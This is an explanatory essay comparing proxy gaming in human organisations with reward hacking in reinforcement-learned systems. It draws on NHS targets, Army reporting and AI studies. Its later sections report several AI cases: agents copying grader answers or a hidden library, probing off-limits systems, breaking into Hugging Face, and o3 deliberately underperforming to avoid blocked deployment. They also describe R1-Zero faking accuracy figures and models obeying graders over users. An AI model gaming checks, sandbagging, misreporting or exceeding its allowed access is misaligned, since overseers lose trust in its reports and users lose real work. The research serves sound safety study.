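# How proxy gaming by human organisations differs from proxy gaming by learned systems

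## What is proxy gaming, and who does it?

Proxy gaming means raising a measured score in ways that do not serve the score's purpose. It can arise wherever someone cannot observe what they want and rewards a number instead. Known cases come from hospitals, schools, armies and factories, and from computer programs that learn by trial and error. Economists, public administration scholars and machine-learning researchers have each written about it, mostly using their own terms.

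In the early 2000s the British government set a target that patients in England's National Health Service (NHS) should be able to see a general practitioner (GP) within 48 hours, and in 2004 it added a financial incentive. In trying to meet the target, many practices sharply cut the number of appointments that patients could book ahead, as *Patient experience of access to primary care* reports. This kept slots free for people who rang that day, so they could be seen within the limit. Someone who wanted a routine appointment the following week had to wait until then to ring, with no guarantee of getting one. A voter raised this with the prime minister, Tony Blair, during the 2005 election campaign, and Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, used the exchange as their example of gaming by people who broadly share the aims of those above them.

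It is less clear how common the practice was. *Too few GPs real cause of appointment chaos* (Public Finance, 2005) reports that 30% of patients could not book more than two days ahead, according to a survey of 117,000 patients by the Healthcare Commission, then the regulator. Ward's *The patient will see you now* reports much lower figures from the health department, with the share of surgeries that allowed no advance booking falling from 7.7% in December 2004 to 3.6% the following March. Both sources could be right, because the survey asked patients, while the department counted only surgeries with a total ban.

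The other case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game that OpenAI used for experiments in 2016. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress round the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a player who raced well would also score well. The program they trained instead circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the program scored on average 20% more than human players without needing to finish the race, even though it caught fire and rammed other boats.

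### What counts as gaming

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal that is hard to measure. The *principal* is whoever sets the task and the measure, such as a ministry, a headquarters or a developer, and the *true goal* is what the principal wants. The *agent* is whoever acts under the measure, such as an officer, a hospital or a trained program. For the boat, the proxy was points and the true goal was to finish the race fast. For the doctors, the proxy was access within 48 hours. Their true goal is unusually easy to establish because John Hutton, a health minister, stated it in Parliament in May 2004. According to Hansard (2004), the official record, he said that patients should be able to see a GP within 48 hours and also to book further ahead. A practice that ended advance booking improved its result on the 48-hour measure but failed to meet the second part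 of that goal.

*Proxy gaming*, then, is raising the proxy by means that do not serve the true goal, or that harm it. Machine-learning researchers call it *reward hacking* when the agent is a system that they train or test on a numerical reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the conditions for it a precise form. Let $\pi$ and $\pi'$ be two ways of behaving that are open to the agent, and let $J$ measure how well each does. The proxy is hackable if some such pair satisfies

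$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

A proxy is hackable if a change of behaviour can improve the score and worsen the result. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans a house with three rooms of equal value. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the second job is worth twice as much. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though the kitchen still earns nothing. An incomplete proxy can therefore be unhackable, but in general it rarely is. Skalse and colleagues prove that once the agent can mix its behaviours with any probabilities, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank behaviours exactly as the true goal does, plus the trivial case where one of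 the two measures is constant. The definition requires only that a harmful change of this kind be possible, so it can apply to a ministry's target as easily as to a robot's reward.

Many bad outcomes under a target are not gaming. John Reid, the health secretary in 2005, claimed that about 3% of GPs had misunderstood the target, believing that they had to see everyone within 48 hours or that a practice could not combine a 48-hour priority with forward booking. *Doctors accuse Labour over 48-hour GP target* (Bloomfield, 2005) reports that the doctors' union instead blamed a shortage of doctors and nurses. Each side had an interest in its own explanation, and patients who phoned would have heard the same refusal either way. Honest error and gaming differ in what sustains the behaviour. A practice that has misread the rule keeps refusing bookings until someone corrects it, even if the refusals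 do nothing for its figures, whereas a practice that is gaming refuses bookings because the refusals help its figures. This test does not depend on what the agent understands, so it also covers the boat, which circled because circling scored points. Whether gaming is unwitting, knowing or deceptive is a separate question.

Measurement noise is different again, because the figure changes or is inaccurate without anyone having changed their conduct. Public Finance notes that local health bodies called primary care trusts reported that around 99% of patients saw a GP in time, while 12% of patients told the Healthcare Commission that they had not been able to. Gaming, sloppy records or patients' faulty memories could each produce that gap. Bevan and Hood list four situations that look alike to a central office when a target is reported as met: all is well; the measured work is fine but the unmeasured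 work has suffered; staff have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose; or staff have missed the target and doctored the data.

A clerk who steals from the till harms his employer, but this is not proxy gaming because no score rises. Falsifying a waiting-time return is also dishonest, but it counts as gaming because it works through the proxy. A similar question arises in machine learning, where some researchers put tampering with the machinery that records the reward in a separate category. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, which is consistent with counting the falsified return as gaming.

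### Goodhart, Campbell and four mechanisms

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to use the quantity of money to guide policy, and each tended to choose whichever measure of money had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst in the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia lists his conference paper as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that a central banking blog reposted unsigned, he calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation.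 The version most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

In 1976, the American psychologist Donald Campbell made a wider claim about social statistics. He argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's remark is about an indicator becoming unreliable, while Campbell's claim also covers harm to the process it measures. Both happened in the appointments case. The 48-hour figure became a poor guide to how easily patients could see a doctor, and seeing a doctor became harder for patients who needed to plan.

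Bevan and Hood explain Goodhart's law by the behaviour of the people being measured, who change what they do once they know the data will be used to control them. This is one way a proxy can fail, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four.

*Regressional* failure comes from selecting on an imperfect proxy, which also selects for the proxy's error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. In the simplest model, $M = G + \text{noise}$, where $M$ is the proxy and $G$ the true goal. If $G$ and the noise are independent bell curves with mean zero and equal spread, a candidate's expected $G$ is half of the observed $M$, so high scorers fall short of their scores on average, but a higher score still predicts a higher $G$. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows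 that if the noise instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that extreme errors are much more common, then among the very highest scores a higher $M$ goes with a lower $G$.

*Extremal* failure occurs when pursuing high scores leads to conditions outside the range in which anyone had observed how the proxy relates to the goal. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design limit, so the link between its readings and storm damage changes in the most damaging storms.

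*Causal* failure occurs when the principal's own action breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. For example, a planner might use a model of wind speeds to choose a site for windmills, then build so many there that they change the wind the model described.

*Adversarial* failure occurs when another agent with different goals exploits the principal's reliance on the proxy. Manheim (2018) cites the energy company Enron as an example in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. An automated market set electricity prices by known criteria, and an owner of power plants or power lines could legally shift those prices in its favour by choosing when to schedule maintenance.

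Of the four mechanisms, only the adversarial one needs a second party with aims of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant also count incentive schemes as adversarial, and define the agent's goal under such a scheme as its original goal plus the principal's metric. The GPs fit this well. They kept their existing goals, the government added the target, and the practices found the easiest way to satisfy the two combined.

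The boat is harder to classify. It looks extremal, because points and racing may well go together in ordinary play, and the search found an unusual part of the game where they don't. Calling it adversarial requires treating the trained program as a party with aims. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reserves the adversarial label for programs that actively manipulate the proxy. It judges the 2022 models in its own experiments too weak to do this, and warns that its results may stop holding once models are strong enough.

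### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning is the method that produced the boat, and developers also use it to train language models. At its centre is the *policy*, the system's rule for choosing actions. It takes in what the system observes, such as the game screen, and gives a probability for each possible action. In modern systems a neural network computes these probabilities, and the rule resides in the network's *weights*, a very large set of numbers. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, for instance one game. Along the way the environment or a scoring program issues *rewards*, which are also just numbers, and the training algorithm adds them up:

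$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The average of this total over many episodes is the $J$ defined earlier. The algorithm then performs a *weight update*, shifting the weights slightly so that actions taken in episodes with high totals become more probable, and the next batch of episodes begins.

This loop can produce a circling boat roughly as follows. Early policies steer almost at random. In some episode the boat happens to pass through the lagoon and hit three targets, so the update makes that steering a little more likely. Later episodes reach the lagoon more often, which gives the updates more chances to favour good timing. The race is never part of the calculation. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, describes the points as a shaping reward, which makes a task easier to learn by rewarding steps along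 the way, and observes that this one changed which policy was best. On that reading, the training worked correctly and the fault lay in the reward. Skalse and colleagues assume only that training searches through one candidate policy after another and tends towards higher proxy reward, not that it finds the best policy.

A language model's actions are pieces of text, and an episode may be a single answer or a long working session with files and software tools. A program can supply the reward, for example by checking whether computer code passes its tests. Where no program can do this, developers often train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict human judgements, and use it to score the first. The reward model's score is a proxy for human judgements, which are themselves a proxy for what the developers want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives a hypothetical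 case in which informative answers are better and also tend to be longer. A reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better. This is Manheim and Garrabrant's causal failure in a learned measure.

Many language models also write a *chain of thought*, reasoning text that comes before or between their actions. People can read it for clues to how one attempt went, but it doesn't record the weight updates that shaped the policy.

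### Who, exactly, is gaming?

In human organisations, a person, a unit or the whole organisation can game a proxy. For example, a receptionist turns a caller away, a practice adopts same-day booking, and a health service announces that it has met its target. The receptionist may not know that the target exists. Published accounts of this case disagree about which level did the gaming. Bevan and Hood say that primary care trusts refused the bookings, whereas Public Finance and *Patient experience of access to primary care* attribute the change to practices. The difference matters because Hutton told Parliament that the trusts were responsible for checking that practices let patients book ahead, so the trusts either missed the gaming or did it themselves. The principal can be involved as well, since Goodhart notes that authorities who have set a target may overlook manipulation in order to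 claim a success.

In a learned system, proxy gaming can be attributed to the training process, the trained policy or a single run. It can occur at one of these levels without the others, just as easily as in an organisation. Training can favour a trick that no designer thought of. The finished policy can keep using that trick after training has ended. A single run can find a loophole that training never rewarded and that the same policy rarely uses.

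The test for honest error gives different results depending on whether the system is still training. Suppose the boat stops earning points for hitting the lagoon targets and earns them for finishing the race instead. If training is still under way, further updates should reduce the circling, so the behaviour depends on the score. Once training is over and the weights are fixed, the boat keeps circling even though it earns no points, much like a practice that has misread the rule.

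Many false comparisons between institutions and AI match the wrong levels. The old contrast between people who scheme and machines that go wrong by accident compares one person's plan with an entire training process. The contrast reverses when a ministry's slow, unplanned drift is compared with a single run in which a language model writes out a plan to fool its tests. A better comparison would pair the budgets, bonuses and dismissals that shape an organisation with the weight updates that shape a policy, a practice's booking routine with the trained policy, and the receptionist with a single run. Even these pairs are inexact, because the receptionist remembers yesterday's callers, while a run of a finished model ordinarily leaves its weights unchanged.

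## How does gaming begin in an organisation and in a learned system?

A reward can change behaviour as an *incentive* or through *selection*. An incentive is a consequence that someone foresees and acts to gain or avoid, so it can change behaviour before anyone receives it. For example, a hospital manager who hears that ministers plan to dismiss the heads of failing hospitals may start trying to improve the hospital's figures the same week, before anyone has lost a job. Selection happens only after a reward arrives, by making the behaviour that preceded it more common. Weight updates in reinforcement learning work this way, whether or not the system has any concept of being scored.

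The difference affects which tricks can appear, and when. In the simplest model of an incentive, a manager adopts a trick if

$$B > c + qS,$$

where $B$ is the benefit she expects from a better figure, $c$ is what the trick costs her, $q$ is the chance that someone catches her and $S$ is the penalty if they do. All four are her own estimates of things that have not happened. She can therefore adopt a trick that she has never tried, and a threat that nobody ever carries out can still stop her.

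### The NHS star ratings

England's health service is an unusually well-documented case of reward as an incentive. From 2001 the Department of Health published a yearly star rating for each NHS trust, a public body that runs a hospital or an ambulance service, for example. The rating combined about 50 kinds of targets into a single score and gave special weight to a few "key targets". Under this system, which Bevan and Hood call "targets and terror", managers of trusts that did badly faced public embarrassment and a higher risk of dismissal.

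From 1996, ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. In 2002–03 this became a key target in the star ratings. Reported performance jumped, and by the end of that year even the worst service was close to 70%. The target hadn't changed, so the most likely cause of the jump is the new penalty for missing it.

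Emergency departments improved too. The share of patients who spent more than four hours there fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004, even though more people were coming in. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, also found evidence that the shorter stays had made patients more satisfied, although in surveys patients reported longer waits than the official figures showed. For planned operations, England can be compared with the rest of the United Kingdom, which had no star ratings. In March 2003 English hospitals reported almost nobody waiting more than 12 months for admission, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. A general improvement across British health care is therefore an unlikely explanation, but better-looking records remain a possible one, because the health services reported all four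 figures themselves.

The Commission for Health Improvement, then the inspectorate, found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had gamed these same targets by "correcting" response times to under eight minutes. In uncorrected records, the number of calls falls unevenly as response times get longer, but in the corrected records it spiked at eight minutes. This strongly suggests that staff had reclassified times of between eight and nine minutes.

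To meet a four-hour target in emergency departments, some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of letting them in. Another target required a bed within 12 hours of an emergency admission, and some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. Doctors told their union that hospitals had drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring waits. The extra staff are a borderline case of gaming, since the patients who came that week did get treated faster.

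In the most harmful case that Bevan and Hood report, an eye clinic at a major hospital met its waiting-time target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and the true number is probably higher.

From the studies they gathered, Bevan and Hood put the share of units that gamed at between 7% and 33%. The upper figure matches the ambulance trusts, and the lower one matches spot checks on hospital waiting lists in 2002, which found deliberate misreporting at three of 41 trusts. The range covers different kinds of gaming in different kinds of organisation, so it isn't a margin of error around one true rate. Nobody audited the data systematically, and most of the evidence surfaced by chance, through particular inquiries or anecdotes. Bevan and Hood conclude that they do not know how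 far the reported improvements were genuine or how far losses elsewhere offset them.

It is also unclear how much of the gaming began because of the star ratings. In 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Three of them had been doing so for about three years or more, so they began before the first star rating. The cases ranged from apparently deliberate manipulation by managers or staff to junior staff following an established but incorrect procedure. The latter could have happened without anyone weighing benefits against penalties.

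So foresight is not the only thing that leads organisations to game. Bevan and Hood, who sort providers into four types by motive, describe a "Gresham's law" of gaming, after the rule that bad money drives out good. Honest providers learn from results, as well as from warnings, that honesty puts them at a disadvantage, and they begin to game. Dismissal could have a similar effect without anyone learning anything. If ministers keep the managers who hit their targets and remove those who miss, and gamers hit them more often, the share of gamers will grow even if no individual changes. This is selection in the same sense as in training, but it is far slower and acts on few cases.

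### Ratchets, thresholds and distorted output

Bevan and Hood trace the forms of gaming found in England back to Soviet industry, where state enterprises worked under production targets for about 60 years.

The *ratchet effect* arises when planners base next year's target on this year's output. A factory director who expects to stay in the job has a reason to hold production down, because a very good year will make the next target much harder. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove, who wrote in 1958 that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". Researchers found the same pattern in NHS cost targets in the 1990s.

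The *threshold effect* arises when everyone has the same target. Those below it have a reason to improve, while those above it can let their performance slip to the standard. English ambulance services aimed for 75% and did not go far beyond it. There were strong allegations that some got there by moving depots from the countryside to towns, which would have left rural patients waiting longer than eight minutes. A planner can't easily fix both the threshold effect and the ratchet effect, because tailoring each target to past performance weakens the first and strengthens the second, and a single standard for all does the opposite.

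*Output distortion* means reaching a target by sacrificing something important that no one measures. Soviet factories usually sacrificed quality, and the English eye clinic sacrificed follow-up care.

Learned systems can produce threshold effects and output distortion without foresight, because both follow from how the score is defined. Suppose a developer rewards a program-writing model with 1 if its code passes a set of tests and 0 if it doesn't. Code that barely passes earns as much as excellent code, so the reward doesn't train the model to do better than pass. If the tests don't measure readability, training can make the code less readable for any gain in the pass rate.

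In a ratchet, the factory director gives up output now in return for an easier target next year. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reproduce that trade only if both years fall within one episode, since the algorithm doesn't credit an action with rewards from later episodes. A simple game-playing agent that trains on separate games therefore can't learn to hold back in one game to make the next one easier.

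Language models can also begin gaming after reading about the consequences of a score. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI describes a question-answering test in which the model learns that scoring above a certain level will block its deployment. The released version of o3, a reasoning model from 2025, deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% before the last stages of its training. OpenAI attributes this at least partly to the threatened consequences. One test built to provoke this behaviour can't show how common it is elsewhere. But here a learned system did hold back because of what a high score would bring later, which is the core of the ratchet effect.

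### One training update, step by step

In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on an incident in July, when its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI reviewed the training records to find out where the behaviour came from. One case shows how training can turn a single exploit into a habit.

OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library, a reusable package of code, without access to the original program. The agent was supposed to send test inputs to the hidden original and write code that gave the same outputs. Instead, it obtained the original and copied it exactly into its submission. It received a positive reward, and training reinforced the behaviour.

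The process that turns reward into reinforcement is mechanical. OpenAI doesn't give the details of its algorithm, so the following example uses a common kind of method and invented numbers.

The policy first makes eight attempts at the task, each sampled separately from its probabilities. In seven, the agent tries to write the library honestly and fails. In the eighth, it notices that it can reach the original library and copies it. Chance plays a part, because the sampling could have gone otherwise. But the copying itself was not accidental, since by OpenAI's account the real agent realised what it could do.

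The scoring program then compares each submission with the original. The seven failures get 0 and the copy gets 1, the same score an honest reconstruction of the library would have received. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a problem of compression, in which a score reduces many different behaviours to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same score.

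Next, the algorithm compares each score with the average, which is 0.125. The copying attempt is 0.875 above it and each of the others is 0.125 below. These differences determine how strongly and in which direction each attempt changes the weights.

Finally, the weight update makes the text and commands of the eighth attempt slightly more probable and those of the other seven slightly less probable. In a method this simple, the update covers the whole winning attempt, so the agent's first reading of the instructions, its decision to look around the system and the copying all get the same credit. The updated policy, which makes the next eight attempts, is slightly more likely to do all three.

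Over many such updates the result depends on three quantities. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy uses the exploit, and let $R_e$ and $R_h$ be the average rewards for exploiting and for honest work. The policy's expected reward is then $J = pR_e + (1-p)R_h$. If a single adjustable number $\theta$ controls $p$ through the usual S-shaped curve, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the average push on $\theta$ is proportional to

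$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)(R_e - R_h).$$

If $p$ is zero, the push is zero too, and training can't reinforce an exploit that no run ever produces, by chance or by reasoning, however high its reward would be. This restriction doesn't apply to the hospital manager, whose inequality contains no $p$. Once the exploit does appear in training, the push is small at first and grows as $p$ rises towards one half.

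Because of the last factor, the push towards the exploit is stronger on difficult tasks. Suppose the exploit always earns 1. If honest work succeeds 80% of the time, the gap between the two average rewards is 0.2. If it succeeds only 5% of the time, the gap is 0.95, and the push is nearly five times as strong. An officer whose compulsory training takes more days than are available is under similar pressure, though he can foresee it.

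Consistent with this, OpenAI's reviews of its models' reasoning show that cheating rose over the training runs behind the incident. Most of it consisted of finding answers on public websites or in old versions of files. Agents also increasingly probed parts of their environment meant to be off limits, especially when the tools they expected were missing or broken. One agent had to give a post on a practice social media site a particular time stamp, but the site's interface had no function for setting the time, so honest work would have earned no reward. The agent found a way to change the time from outside the interface, and the training program rewarded the agent for doing so.

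OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty tasks and has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has seen, but that the scale of training makes it hard to catch every faulty task. Another difficulty is that developers often want an agent to find a shortcut, much as a health minister might be pleased to see extra staff in an emergency department. The reward alone doesn't separate the shortcuts developers want from those they don't.

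Reinforcement may not have caused the whole increase. The models were becoming more capable over the same period, and a more capable model will find more exploits even if it is no more inclined to use them. OpenAI also reviewed its own training runs afterwards, when it already knew what it was looking for.

Hiding how performance will be scored affects the two mechanisms differently. Bevan and Hood suggest leaving the details of targets uncertain until the measurement period is over, so that managers can't plan around them. Hiding the scoring rule from a model in training may stop it from reasoning its way to an exploit, but if a run finds one without planning to, the update will still reinforce it.

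### Does reinforcement learning make gaming more common?

One way to study how gaming begins in learned systems is to compare finished models. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek office-like computing jobs, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. Each job had an honest solution but also allowed shortcuts. One job was to search a large log file for certain records, which takes about eight steps. In one run, o3 found the grader's answer file and copied the answers, which took two steps.

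The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 share an architecture and the same *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%), compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero (10.0% to 18.5%). The gap was about as large in each of the four groups of tasks.

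One pair of models can't establish that reinforcement learning caused the difference. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models differed in everything DeepSeek did after pretraining. R1-Zero had reinforcement learning, but it also lacked V3's examples of good answers. Those examples may have taught V3 to do jobs in the expected way, which would explain part of the gap. The intervals may also be too narrow, because Thaman counts each separately scored step as one observation, although an agent that cheats at one step may well be more likely to cheat at the next.

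The other developers' models show the same pattern. Those whose later training was mainly reinforcement learning on reasoning had higher exploit rates than other models from the same developer. OpenAI's o3, for example, had a rate of 11.8%, compared with 0.9% for GPT-4o. But the two Claude models at 0% also had reinforcement learning, as one component of a broader process, and were about as good at the tasks as o3. So neither reinforcement learning nor capability is enough on its own to produce high exploit rates. What the training rewarded and what else it included seem to matter.

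Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same shortcuts. The typical honest solution grew from 12 steps to 23, and exploit rates rose for all 13 models. R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0% to 1.8%, an increase too small to mean much by itself. From $R_e - R_h$, one would expect this pattern across models after training on hard tasks, but the weights were fixed throughout. Either past training had left the models with a habit of taking shortcuts when work gets hard, or they were weighing the effort during the task.

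Some learned systems have clearly deliberated before gaming a measure. In one task, R1-Zero had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the program that would check its submission and worked out that the checker never opened the model file. It then submitted an empty file with plausible, made-up accuracy figures. In its reasoning, it described this as prioritising a valid submission when time was short. It deliberated much as a hospital trust manager does when studying the definition of a "bed" before buying more trolleys.

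### Do trained policies seek reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning usually won't give a policy the aim of getting reward, and that a policy able to study its checker need not have that aim. He calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

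Suppose a person trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button each time it succeeds. Each press strengthens the computations that led to success, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but Turner expects that it won't. Its training has never strengthened the idea of pressing the button. By then it also steers towards tidy rooms, and it can predict that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish where it is.

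Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce systems that pursue high reward. The same reasoning would predict that people aim to pass on their genes, since evolution selected for that, but most people don't. Training also selects for everything that reliably accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things, so the rewards can't determine which of these the robot will learn to seek.

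Some theorems guarantee a reward-maximising policy, but they assume that the agent explores its options thoroughly. Turner points out that a real agent that tried everything at least once would soon destroy itself. People disagree about how far his argument extends beyond the policy-gradient methods he had in mind, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards of sampled attempts. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

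Turner acknowledged a weak point in his argument as it applies to current agents, which is that starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations in a way he had not yet tried to analyse. His robot begins with no computations about its button, so there are none for the reward to strengthen. A language model has been trained on text about graders, tests and rewards before reinforcement learning starts. If it mentions them in an early run that scores well, the update strengthens that reasoning along with everything else in the run.

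Something like this appears to happen. OpenAI studied metagaming in o3 during a stretch of training that aimed only at capability, before any safety training. The model reasoned more and more about how its tasks were graded or supervised, even in settings where the total length of its reasoning barely changed. The share of alignment-test samples in which it said it might be facing such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

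Yet OpenAI saw very little successful reward hacking during the same period. This counts against the simplest explanation, that a model hacks, gets rewarded and so learns to think about graders. OpenAI believes that thinking about graders is useful for much more than hacking. For example, a programmer who asks what the hidden tests will check may just be trying to get the work right.

What a model writes about graders is in any case weak evidence of what moves it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint project of OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, tested this by changing what a model believed. They made two copies of the same model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. For one copy these implied that graders reward a certain coding style, $f$, while the developer prefers the opposite style.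 For the other copy they implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader likes } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader dislikes } f).$$

The gap should be near zero for a model that ignores both the developer and the grader, negative for one that follows the developer, and positive for one that follows the grader. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow across successive versions of o3 from the same kind of capability training. The gaps stayed small when the documents set the user or the developer against some other authority and left the grader out.

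The same method worked on honesty. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The model's belief about whether graders reward honesty or task completion strongly affected whether a late version of o3 kept the promise, but made little difference for an early version.

These results go against the expectation that reward would play at most a minor part in what trained systems pursue. They don't settle Turner's main claim, which is about what a system values for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it pleases the grader only as a means to another end, such as avoiding modification. They also tested unfinished versions of one model family, without the safety training that released models get.

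Still, one of their examples comes close to Turner's test. A user asked a version of a model from late in training for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. After some reasoning, the model disregarded the request and answered 4. It gave up the task for the reward, and its weights were not updated between when it read about the grader and when it answered.

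Selection can produce a policy that responds to incentives, so gaming by a language-model agent can begin either as a habit selected in training or as a response to incentives. Højmark and colleagues note that some models hack from a narrow habit, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, without ever thinking about reward. If developers tell such a model that they have introduced a stricter grader, it will probably keep skipping tests until further training changes its weights. A model that reasons about its grader may change its behaviour as soon as it reads the announcement, as a hospital manager would.

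## Does the gamer know what it is doing?

Proxy gaming has three grades of intent, which are *unwitting*, *knowing* and *deceptive*. An unwitting agent raises the proxy without understanding that this fails to serve the true goal. A knowing agent understands this and does it anyway, and a deceptive agent also aims to mislead whoever scores or supervises it. To have this understanding, an agent needs some working representation of both the measure and its purpose that it can use when choosing what to do. The agent need not feel guilt or have any experience at all, so the grades can apply to a language model whether or not it is conscious.

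Suppose a software agent has to repair a program that calculates delivery charges, and tests check the charge for five addresses. The agent reports "task complete" and the tests pass, but the program still gives wrong charges for most other addresses. That report could have come about in at least three ways.

In one case, training has rewarded the agent for stopping as soon as tests pass and never for checking further. It patches a line, sees five tests pass and stops, without registering that other addresses exist. In another, the agent notices that the tests cover only five addresses and types the five expected charges into the program, even though it can tell that the owner wants correct charges everywhere. It leaves the list where anyone who opens the file will see it. In the last, it types in the same charges, disguises them as a general formula and writes a summary meant to stop the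 owner from looking.

Unwitting gaming and deceptive gaming produce the same score and the same message, so an owner who reads only those can't tell them apart.

### Saints, triers, gamers and maniacs

Most writers on institutions classify people by motive. Bevan and Hood, for example, describe four types of health care provider, which differ in whether they share the central authorities' aims and in how they handle bad news.

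*Saints* may not share all of those aims, but their sense of public service is so strong that they report their own failings. In 2000, St George's Healthcare NHS Trust twice drew attention to a run of bad results in its heart and lung transplant programme. It suspended the transplants itself before the government withdrew its status as a designated centre.

*Honest triers* broadly share the centre's aims. They don't advertise their failures, but they don't doctor the figures either. Bevan and Hood's example is the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where many children died after heart surgery in the 1990s and the hospital didn't try to hide the evidence.

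*Reactive gamers* also broadly share the aims, but they game a target when they have a reason and an opportunity. Refusing advance GP appointments is an example.

*Rational maniacs* do not share the aims of those who set the targets, and they manipulate data to conceal what they are doing. Bevan and Hood's example is Harold Shipman, a GP who killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. They call him rational because he appeared able to stop killing when he had good reason to think he was under suspicion. He is an odd example of gaming, because he was hiding murders rather than trying to meet a target.

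In Bevan and Hood's account, only the last two types game, and both do so knowingly, so the scheme has no type for people who game without realising it. It also assigns each provider a single type, though a person may be scrupulous about one report and careless about the next. A study of the US Army found people who behaved like reactive gamers but sincerely described themselves as closer to honest triers.

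### The Army's missing 41 days

Wong and Gerras (2015), both former Army officers who worked at the US Army War College, begin *Lying to Ourselves* with the problem that the Army required more training than companies had time to complete. A 2002 study at the college found that higher headquarters required 297 days of training from company commanders, who had only 256 training days available. In 2012 the Army's inspector general found that companies in the cycle that prepares units for deployment could not complete all their compulsory training and administrative tasks at any of the 16 locations inspected.

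A commander who spent every available day on required training would therefore have covered about 86% of it. The officers Wong and Gerras spoke to said they could seldom report a figure like that. If units can't comply with everything and rarely admit it, some of their reports must be false, whatever the character of the people who sign them.

To find out how officers dealt with this, Wong and Gerras held discussions with "scores" of them, along with some civilians. They spoke to captains at two bases, majors at a third, staff officers in the Pentagon and former commanders of battalions and brigades. The officers usually began with denials. One captain said he had never given a false report. After about 20 minutes, officers would hint that units had "got creative" or "checked the box", and after conceding that much, they gave examples more freely.

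One captain described a nine-man squad in which the smartest soldier took an online course nine times so that everyone would have a certificate. Another captain, newly in charge of a platoon, found his sergeant printing certificates with other people's names on them. A third had reported for months that 90% of his vehicles were ready, while believing that they would all break down if he was ordered to move them.

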